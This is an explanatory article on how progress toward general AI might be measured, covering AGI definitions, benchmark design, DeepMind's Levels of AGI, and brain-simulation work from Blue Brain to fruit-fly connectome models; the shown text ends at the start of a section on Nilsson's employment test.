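# Measuring progress toward general AI: brain simulation, professional tasks, learning on the job and other proposed tests

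## What a measure of progress toward general AI has to do

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Definitions differ on which abilities the system needs, which humans it must match and at what cost. AI companies say general AI is their goal and forecasters predict when it will arrive, but there is no agreed way to measure how far off it is. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that its model GPT-6 Astra might be general AI or close to it. Afterward, for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) spoke to one researcher who says general AI arrived with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) and to others who think today's systems still lack something essential.

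Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. He meant machines that could replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", from running a mine to planning a battle, and he added that they need not be conscious. The researchers who made the term popular had not read his paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title *Real AI*. Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he didn't love the term, and points out that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a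 fully clear idea what "intelligence" means.

The name caught on anyway. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes this to frustration with projects like the chess computer Deep Blue, which some researchers saw as a distraction from building broadly capable machines. Definitions have since multiplied. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also lists definitions based on economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output.

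These differences can move a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Both forecasts are outdated, but the 69-year gap is still informative because they came from the same pool of respondents.

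### Human-level at what price, and next to whom?

Katja Grace (2014) went through the ways in which "human-level" is not the natural endpoint it sounds like in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, her notes for an online group reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

The first ambiguity Grace raises is price. A machine that can do a person's work at any price is very different from one that can do it for a person's wage. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she gave the example of AI that can do what a human does but costs a billion dollars an hour. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Grace (2015) thought the expensive kind could plausibly arrive years before the affordable kind, and should arguably matter much less to the economy. People often picture the two arriving together, though. Readers can't tell from a test score which kind was tested unless the cost is reported too.

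A measure also has to specify which tasks count. These could be anything a person can earn money from, anything a person is useful for, or only mental tasks, in which case it also has to specify whether daydreaming counts. Counting replaced workers doesn't settle the question. Almost everyone once worked in farming, so by that standard farm machinery reached human level long ago, which is probably not a conclusion anyone wants. It is also unclear how to count a machine that replaces people because it is cheap but does the job worse.

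A measure that compares AI with people also has to specify which people, and three recent proposals differ on this. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compare a system only with adults who already have the skill in question. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, want a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a single "well-educated adult". The choice can greatly change how the same system rates. At translating a contract from Korean, for example, almost any translation program beats the median of a representative sample of American adults, because most of them read no Korean, but the same program might not beat the median professional translator.

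Grace's last point most challenges the idea of a finishing line. Machines pick up different skills at different rates, so by the time one is at least as good as people at *everything*, it will be far better than people at many things, as computers have long been at arithmetic. Such a machine would look more like something "very super-human" than like a colleague. Gubrud made a similar observation in 1997, that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would not get tired, and its owners could copy it without a 20-year education.

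A looser definition would require only that a machine be competitive with a person overall, with its strengths making up for its gaps. Grace is unimpressed by this definition, since a company may already pay more for a microscope than for an employee. But she warns that the effects people expect from human-level AI may appear before any machine meets the strict definition. A measure that tests only for the strict definition would miss those effects.

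### Tests with two outcomes

Many of the best-known proposals are tests that a machine either passes or fails. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a judge converses by text and tries to tell whether a human or a machine is replying. The coffee test, which Goertzel and colleagues took from a remark by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Goertzel's robot college student test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes the way people do and get the degree. According to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

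These tests have real attractions. Anyone can picture a pass, and nobody has to haggle over how many points a cup of coffee is worth. A failure can be informative too: as Morris and colleagues observe, one task that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system falls short. (Even that depends on the task. A language model fails the coffee test for want of arms, and Morris and colleagues don't think general AI needs any.)

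A pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how close a system came to passing. A robot that finds the coffee and fills the machine but can't work out the last button gets the same result as a robot that never finds the kitchen. In 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft of general relativity with much of the right mathematics but the wrong field equations. It would be astonishing if an AI system got that far from 1911 knowledge, yet on a strict reading of Hassabis's test it would fail, just like a system that produced gibberish. Until a system passes, every result is a fail, which doesn't help in judging whether a pass is one year away or thirty.

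Passing a test can also mislead. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of chess. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". They also worried that there might be a trick to it, a device that is to human thought as the wheel is to the leg. They were right to worry, because Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could do nothing else. The essay's second example is driverless cars, which its author thinks he would have taken for a sign of general AI had he been working in the 1960s. Google's engineers got theirs working partly by mapping almost every road in the country beforehand.

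Something similar has happened to the Turing test. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models already passed some versions of it, and they thought the test often showed how easy people are to fool. The MIRI essay presents Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which machines must be able to do economically important jobs, as a better, broader challenge. But the employment test becomes a scale once someone lists the jobs and counts how many a machine can do.

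### What a scale needs

Most scales for measuring AI rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark score is easy to get, but interpreting it as progress toward general AI requires several further decisions. Much of the disagreement in this field arises because people make those decisions differently or don't notice that they have made them.

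Anyone designing a measure of progress toward general AI has to decide what to count, such as jobs, tasks, mental abilities, puzzles or hours of work. No list can be complete, because a general system could by definition do things nobody thought to write down. Morris and colleagues therefore want a "living benchmark", with an agreed procedure for adding new tasks.

Then the items need weights. Suppose one system scores 95 out of 100 on programming and 15 on learning an unfamiliar job, and another scores 55 on both. With equal weights, they tie at 55. If programming carries 80% of the weight, because the tester is thinking about software companies, the first system leads by 79 to 55. If the tester decides that a system is only as general as its weakest ability, the second leads by 55 to 15. All three calculations are correct, but a single average hides the first system's uneven profile (the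 sources often call it "jagged"), meaning that it is far better than people at some abilities and far worse at others.

A human baseline is the scores of a stated group of people on the same tasks, and it lets readers compare a system's score with human performance. The Korean contract shows why the choice of group matters. Test conditions matter too, and Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to get the same instructions and access to tools. Morris and colleagues are less sure that one rule suits every task. They say a test of whether a driverless car is safe enough should probably compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is who would otherwise be on the road.

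The scale also needs an end point, a score at which its designers would say that general AI has been achieved. Without one, a rise from 40 to 60 is some progress, but nobody can tell how much remains. A perfect score is probably a bad end point, because no individual person can do every task either. Even with an end point, equal gains on the scale needn't take equal effort. The last ten points may be harder to gain than the first fifty, or the next model may gain them all.

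It is hardest to show that the score reflects generality. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A short exam can be used to estimate abilities it doesn't test in people, because people who do well on one set of mental tasks tend to do well on others, though researchers still disagree about why. We can't assume the same of machines. Mitchell points out that a machine with a good score on the bar exam or the SAT can't necessarily do what a person with the same score can do. People who take these exams already have ordinary competence that the designers never had to check.

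Even a well-designed test can produce misleading scores. Contamination occurs when test answers leak into a system's training data, so that it can score well from memory. The usual defence is to keep the questions private, but this makes it harder for outsiders to see what the test contains. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Systems that saturate a benchmark may still have weaknesses that its questions don't reveal.

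It is also unclear whether a test should measure a model alone or together with its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during the test. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, because developers often don't disclose its parts and because the whole system is what people use. They admit the odd result that a system can count as more intelligent because it was given better tools, which is a bit like deciding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. Scores also vary by chance, because the same system can give very different answers to the same task on different tries.

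### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the best-known attempt to organize the definitions of general AI. They reviewed nine existing definitions, including the Turing and coffee tests, and concluded that people were confusing how well a system does a task with how many kinds of task it can do. Their scheme grades performance and breadth separately.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems they placed there | General systems they placed there in 2023 |
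|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none |
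| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

To earn a level as a general system, an AI must reach that standard on *most* cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 could write a short essay or a simple program about as well as a competent adult, but they were worse at mathematics and at getting facts right, so "Levels of AGI" rates them Emerging. The paper considers Competent the best match for most earlier ideas of general AI, but suggests that OpenAI's charter describes something closer to Exceptional.

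The two-way grading clears up some arguments. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote in 2023 that language models were already general AI, since they could talk about almost anything and take on tasks nobody had trained them for. In this scheme, that is a claim about breadth. Morris and colleagues mostly accept it, but they deny that breadth is enough when a system is not reliably correct. The scheme also rates what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so a law against AI doctors, for example, would not lower a medical system's level.

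The table is unfinished as a measuring instrument, as its authors acknowledged. They proposed no benchmark and did not say which tasks count, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They guessed that the share of tasks a system must pass would be very high and probably below 100%, but declined to name a figure. If "most" means 60%, a system could rank as Exceptional while failing 40% of the tasks, including every task that involves learning. People could not settle the argument over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the table, because two people could accept every row and still place the model at different levels. Three of the authors, Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, have since joined Burnell and colleagues in proposing ten human abilities to test.

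## Simulating brain regions

The human brain is the one system that nearly everybody agrees is generally intelligent, so one proposed way to measure progress toward general AI is to divide the brain into parts and count how many have a working software equivalent. If the brain has 100 parts and software can stand in for 12 of them, the score is 12%.

A score of 100% would amount to whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote the standard account of how researchers might achieve this, *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They thought emulation had a well-defined goal, unlike AI, for which they saw no "clear metric of how far we are from success".

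The score depends on how the brain is divided, and anatomists divide it in different ways. Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, numbers its areas up to 52. In 2016 Matthew Glasser and colleagues published a map with 180 areas in each half of the brain. The primary visual cortex is a single area on both maps, so a perfect model of it would score about 2% on Brodmann's and about half a percent on Glasser's. Both maps leave out everything beneath the cortex.

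### What counts as reproducing a region

One possible structural standard is that a model reproduces a brain region if it contains enough of the region's biology. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, adapting a scale John Fiala introduced at a workshop.

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | what a part of the brain computes, with no biology |
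| 2. Brain region connectivity | regions as modules, and which ones connect |
| 3. Analog network population | the average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | individual neurons firing, and the changing state of the synapses (connections) between them |
| 5. Electrophysiology | also ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron |
| 6. Metabolome | also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
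| 7–9 | also proteins, how they combine and where in the cell they sit |
| 10–11 | individual molecules, then quantum interactions |

Further down the table, modellers need less understanding and more computing power. To model a region at level 1, they have to know what it computes, which nobody knows for most regions. At level 10 the basic mechanics are familiar, but a computer would have to track every molecule in the brain. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two suggested level 8 or 9, at least to begin with. Grace's 2014 notes for *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* also mention the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that a model would have to include molecular detail and that emulation is therefore infeasible.

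People who expect emulation to work at level 4, 5 or 6 assume what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that there is a cut-off below which the details stop mattering. A programmer can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits, without simulating the currents in its wires, because small variations in the currents don't change the bits. Brains may have a similar cut-off, but if they don't, whole brain emulation isn't feasible.

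The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still treats how much biological detail a brain simulation needs as an open empirical question. It lists features that might matter, including gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons), glial cells (brain cells other than neurons) and neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond to other signals).

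Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation. They call a model an emulation only if it produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. If only the outputs match, it is a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up.

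By the other standard, which is functional, a model reproduces a brain region if it can replace the region and perform its function. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes one meaning of understanding a region as knowing its inputs, outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that a synthetic part could replace it.

The closest experiments involve the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories of events. In 2011 Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California and colleagues recorded from two successive stages of the hippocampus in rats while the rats remembered which of two levers they had pressed. The team fitted a model that predicted the later stage's firing from the earlier stage's. They then impaired the rats' memory by disrupting the circuit with a drug, and found that memory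 improved when they electrically stimulated the later stage with the pattern the model predicted. In 2018 Robert Hampson, Berger and colleagues tried a version of this in a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and the patients' scores on a picture-memory test rose by about a third.

This is impressive, but far from a replacement hippocampus. The models covered one step of processing inside the hippocampus, during one kind of task, and the patients still had the rest of their own hippocampus. If progress is measured by how much brain function has been simulated, this might count as a small fraction of one region.

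A model can do well on either standard while doing badly on the other. Berger's model includes very little biology but performs part of a region's function, while many detailed simulations have no task to perform. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on emulation, complained in MIRI's *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) that the document from the Oxford workshop was almost entirely about getting structural data, and didn't explicitly address how to work out what an unknown system does with its inputs.

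### Detail, size and behaviour

The Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which Henry Markram started in 2005, is the best-known attempt to build in as much biology as possible. In 2015 Markram and colleagues published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, from an area that handles touch. It had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, and it represented the ion channels in different parts of each neuron (level 5). The team had no wiring diagram of the tissue, so they filled the volume with neurons of 55 shapes and used an algorithm to decide where neighbouring branches would connect.

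Markram and colleagues compared the model with laboratory experiments they hadn't used to build it. For example, when they changed the simulated calcium level, the circuit switched between synchronized and irregular firing, much as real tissue does. This is decent evidence that the model's electrical activity was realistic. But the model had no body and no task, so nobody could check whether it did what a patch of rat cortex does for a rat. An article on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data, but notes that several of its original goals proved harder than expected.

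Other teams have prioritized size. In 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle, the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and elsewhere simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Their model had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, and each second of simulated activity took about half a minute of computing. The work was mainly an engineering demonstration that a computer can run a model of this size and detail at a tolerable speed. The team inferred the connections from databases of mouse anatomy, since nobody has mapped them individually, and left out most of the processes by which a brain learns. A test that only counted simulated regions would include all 86 despite these gaps.

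The problem is even more obvious with human brains. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a 2024 simulation from Fudan University in Shanghai with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a person has, on 14,000 graphics chips. It used simple level 4 neurons and took its large-scale connections from brain scans. The Fudan team found that the simulation's activity matched scans of a resting person well, but scans average over huge numbers of neurons. Judged by neuron count, simulation of the human brain was complete in 2024, yet the simulation couldn't do anything like what a person does. Zanichelli and colleagues class human-scale runs as feasibility tests.

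Spaun, a model from 2012, has far fewer neurons but a wider range of behaviour. Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo gave it 2.5 million spiking neurons, a small artificial eye and a simulated arm. It could look at handwritten digits and, depending on the instruction, perform one of eight tasks, such as copying a digit, recalling a list, counting, answering a question about a list or completing a pattern. It wrote its answers with the arm. The team compared its behaviour with people's and found, for instance, that both remembered the beginnings and ends of lists better than the middles.

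Spaun's abilities came from its designers, who decided what each region should compute and then calculated the connections that would make groups of neurons compute it. It couldn't learn a ninth task by itself, and simulating one second of its activity took hours. Even so, Spaun did more that people would recognize as thinking than the Fudan simulation, which had about 34,000 times as many neurons.

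In 2025 the MICrONS collaboration published results that fall somewhere between these. It mapped a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses by the count in the *State of Brain Emulation* report. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded how tens of thousands of the neurons responded while the mouse watched videos. Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on similar recordings from several mice. The network predicted how neurons would respond to new videos and to kinds of images that weren't in its training data. After they fitted it to the MICrONS mouse, its description of how each neuron responded also helped predict the neuron's cell type.

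This model may be the most accurate reproduction of what a piece of mammalian cortex does, and it is mostly ordinary machine learning. It has no spiking neurons and doesn't use the mapped synapses to make its predictions. It is a simulation under Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, but it would score almost nothing on a strict measure of how much of the cortex's structure it reproduces.

### The fruit fly

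Researchers have come closest to combining real wiring with real behaviour in the fruit fly. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain or brain region and the connections between them. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published one for a female fly as part of the FlyWire project. Researchers stained a fly brain with heavy metals, sliced it very thinly and photographed the slices with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons through the pictures, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting the tracing, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*.

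A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but, as Mineault explains, not the exact strength of a synapse, the delay across it or the electrical properties of the neurons on either side. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tried assuming that these missing details didn't matter much. They gave all 127,400 neurons in their model the same simple rule: add up incoming signals, let the total leak away over time and fire if it reaches a threshold. They predicted from the images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, and took the other settings from earlier work. The only number they had left to adjust was how strongly a single synapse affects the receiving neuron.

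When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. At a moderate level of stimulation, this happened in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it happened in 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's wiring.

The researchers then tested the model's predictions on living flies. They used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron in the feeding area would make the proboscis lift. It predicted that 11 would, and 10 of those did when the researchers activated each type with light. Of the other 95 types, only 4 made the proboscis move. This is much stronger evidence than a realistic-looking animation, because the test results could easily have proved the model wrong.

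The model missed two types of neuron, possibly because of its simplifications. One, called Phantom, seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so switching on an inhibitory neuron has no effect, as there is no activity to inhibit. The other, Usnea, probably works through neuropeptides, slower chemical signals that the model leaves out.

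In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu works, connected this model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* covers the announcement, which included a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae and eating. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, software converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model and reads the output of a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Those few neurons work roughly like a steering wheel and pedals, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the walking movements. Eon chose many of the mappings between brain and body by hand, and its engineers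 call the visual system "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does.

It is unclear how much of the behaviour came from the brain model. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus said in The Transmitter's article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, saying it was fair to describe Eon's model as "not a full blown copy of a fly".

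In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) attached a connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons and no legs, to a simulated fly body. They then used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, to teach an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, though the system clearly did not reproduce a fly's brain. The researchers say the exercise teaches us nothing about either animal, but it does show that realistic behaviour is poor evidence of a realistic brain if researchers trained some other part of the system to produce that behaviour.

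The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used the fly's actual connectome as the layout of a controller but trained that controller by reinforcement learning. It also applies to the demonstrations that spread online in September 2026, after Google, Janelia and others released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The map has over 166,000 neurons, and in *A connectomics milestone*, Google Research called it the largest brain map to date. Tom's Hardware, in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, reported that engineers soon had it "playing" the video game Doom. Mineault looked at the demos' code where he could find it, and found that most of them lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a demo in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat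 Saber said it was overtrained on a single song and didn't use its visual input much.

The obvious remedy is to train nothing, as Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did in October in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used the connectome of a different female fly, which covers both the brain and the nerve cord, and kept the settings from Shiu's model for all 172,433 neurons. Two fixed rules connected the network to a simulated body. One turned smells and approaching objects into sensory firing, and the other turned motor firing into movement. Twenty simulated flies then searched for a total of 32 odour sources across nine arenas with walls in the way.

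| Version of the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, each neuron keeping its number and type of connections | 18% |
| Measured wiring, but without the mushroom body (a centre for smell and learning) | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's own speed | 7% |
| The intact fly's leg commands replayed with its senses off | 2% |

This is perhaps the best evidence so far that wiring alone can produce a useful behaviour. The rewired fly is the control that Eon's demonstration lacked. The replay shows that the intact fly was reacting to its surroundings, since the same leg commands made almost no progress without sensory input.

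The simulated fly is still simplified. The rule for turning takes some of its input straight from the mushroom body, so the turning comes partly from the rule rather than entirely from the simulated neurons. When Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already know, 7 passed outright. The escape pathway failed at its last step because a real fly has an electrical link there that the connectome doesn't record. Activating a particular steering neuron turned the simulated body away from that neuron's side, whereas a real fly turns toward it. Any smell activated 68% of the mushroom body neurons that encode smells, compared with 5–10% in a living fly, until the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value.

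In November 2026 a Janelia team presented a digital fly with a more complete body at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in Washington. According to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (Xu, 2026), the team linked each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to neurons as well. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of its command neurons became active in a pattern similar to the one in living flies. This comparison checks the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, a check the digital sphinx would fail.

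The fly's score depends on the measure. The simulation is more or less complete if scored by neurons, but less so if scored by behaviour. The models can feed, groom, walk, turn and follow a smell, and Minnick's can learn to avoid a smell. Eon Systems says its own version mostly lacks hunger, arousal, hormones, learning, and any difference between a fly that has just mated and one that hasn't.

### From flies to people

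*C. elegans* shows that an emulation may not quickly follow a connectome. John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report that OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can demonstrate basic crawling, and that a newer model called BAAIWorm reproduces simple sensing and the worm's zigzag movement. No model reproduces everything the worm does. One reason is that the wiring doesn't fully determine the activity. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from what the anatomy suggested.

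Recording is another bottleneck. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain only if it captures more than 90% of the brain's neurons individually and simultaneously. Nobody has done this in any animal. The closest recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm, and most are too slow to detect individual spikes.

The mapping of larger brains has barely begun. The cubic millimetre that MICrONS mapped is about 0.2% of a mouse brain. The largest comparable piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. The cost of mapping a neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of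 Brain Emulation 2025* projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total down to $86 billion.

Zanichelli and colleagues also scored existing simulations from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. Most represent connections fairly well, but their makers have checked little of the simulations' behaviour.

According to the summary, faithful models of animals with under a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could arrive within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a human model is a few decades away.

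### The cerebellum problem

The human cerebellum sits at the back of the brain, beneath the cortex, and helps coordinate movement. A perfect model of it would include about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Most of these neurons are tiny, and the cerebellum weighs only about 150 of the brain's 1,500 grams.

A team that had simulated only the cerebellum would have finished 80% of the brain by neuron count but 10% by mass. It would have finished none of the areas on Brodmann's map, which covers only the cortex.

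Counting by function gives yet another answer. In 2015 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without a cerebellum. She didn't learn to walk until she was seven, her speech was slurred and her movements were unsteady, but she was married and had a child. If people can do most things without a cerebellum, a perfect model of one would be very little progress toward general AI. Conversely, a perfect model of everything except the cerebellum might be able to hold down a job, but it would score only 20% by neuron count.

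The woman's brain had developed without a cerebellum, and other regions had probably taken over some of its functions. Her case therefore doesn't prove that the cerebellum contributes little to thought, and more generally, what a person can do without a brain region is unreliable evidence of what that region normally does.

Jonas and Kording tested that kind of reasoning on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that people fully understand. They had the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the games as the chip's behaviours and studied it as neuroscientists study brains. When they removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game. A researcher could wrongly conclude that these transistors are specific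 to that game, when they carry out simple operations, such as addition, that many programs use. Other standard methods also revealed patterns, but none led to anything like an engineer's understanding of the chip.

This study offers some support for brain simulation, though people often cite it as evidence against. The simulated chip ran the games perfectly, and running it didn't require the analysis methods to work. Sandberg and Bostrom hope that brains can likewise be simulated from an accurate list of parts and the rules they follow, without anyone understanding the whole. But transistors are simple and predictable, and engineers know exactly what they do, whereas neurons come in hundreds of types, behave partly at random, and have properties that a connectome doesn't record.

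### Is the count worth keeping?

The main strength of this measure is its end point. Nobody needs to argue that a working human brain is capable of general intelligence, whereas benchmark designers always have to defend their choice of tasks. There is also no obvious point at which emulation would have to stop improving before it reached its goal. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, impressed people by turning their statements into questions, but no amount of extra work on that trick would have produced general AI. A brain model that is wrong in some respect can, at least in principle, always be made more like the brain, although this may take enormous computing power.

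The main objection is that AI has advanced without simulating the brain. In a survey that Grace discusses in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46% of participants at conferences on general AI picked whole brain emulation as one of the approaches most likely to contribute to human-level machines, but none of the 100 most-cited AI researchers did. AI systems have since learned to write essays and software without modeling any brain region, while the number of emulated human regions has stayed near zero. Morris and colleagues don't require brain-like processes in their levels of AGI.

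A looser standard, which only required software to perform a region's function, would raise the count. Image-recognition software could then stand in for the visual cortex, and a language model for the language areas. But the measure would no longer depend on anatomy, and would amount to a psychologist's list of mental abilities labeled with the names of brain regions.

The count could also mislead in the other direction, by staying low until shortly before success. A comment under Grace's notes compares emulation to picking the lock on a store of someone else's advanced technology. Slightly better lockpicks get you none of the technology until the lock opens, and then you have all of it. Grace suggests measuring progress in neuroscience but warns that good metrics are hard to find. For example, microscopes already had enough resolution in 2014 but were far too slow, so a chart of resolution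 would have made the problem look solved.

### What one faithful region would show

If researchers replaced a mouse's hippocampus with a computer model and the mouse still learned mazes as well as before, they would show that the model's level of detail is enough for a hippocampus. That would be much more important than adding one region to the count of those simulated. The researchers could then remove features from the model one at a time until the mouse could no longer learn the mazes, and so find out which features they need to record in other regions.

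Some of that knowledge would carry over to other regions. Areas of the cortex have broadly similar layers and cell types, so simulating the first might take decades and the next fifty only a few years. If so, the fraction of regions simulated, such as one out of 180, would be a poor guide to how much work was left. The fly results are a reason for caution, though, since the escape circuit needed an electrical link, while part of the feeding circuit seems to need neuropeptides.

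Accurate simulations of individual regions also don't guarantee an accurate simulation of the whole brain. In the first network that Minnick and colleagues ran, even a faint smell started a loop of neurons exciting one another, and about two thirds of the smell-coding cells kept firing after the smell had gone. Small errors in two separately simulated regions could amplify each other in the same way once the regions are connected.

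Even a faithful simulation of one brain region wouldn't be generally intelligent. A hippocampus helps to store what other parts of the brain have perceived, so without them it has nothing to remember. Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for success therefore move from parts to behaviour. The first are a complete parts list and a scan, followed by a model that sleeps and wakes like a brain, and later one with the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn. One of the last criteria is an emulation that can perform all the tasks of some normally human job, which an employer could test without knowing anything about brain regions.

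## Counting the share of jobs and tasks AI can do

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with the employment test in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He argued that human-level AI would have to be able to do most of the work people are paid for, so he wanted to measure progress by listing people's jobs and working out what fraction machines could do acceptably.

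*Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), a set of slides for a Stanford lecture, picks 22 examples from a list of more than 1,500 jobs. They include paralegal, computer programmer and marriage counsellor, as well as manual jobs such as dishwasher and roofer's helper.

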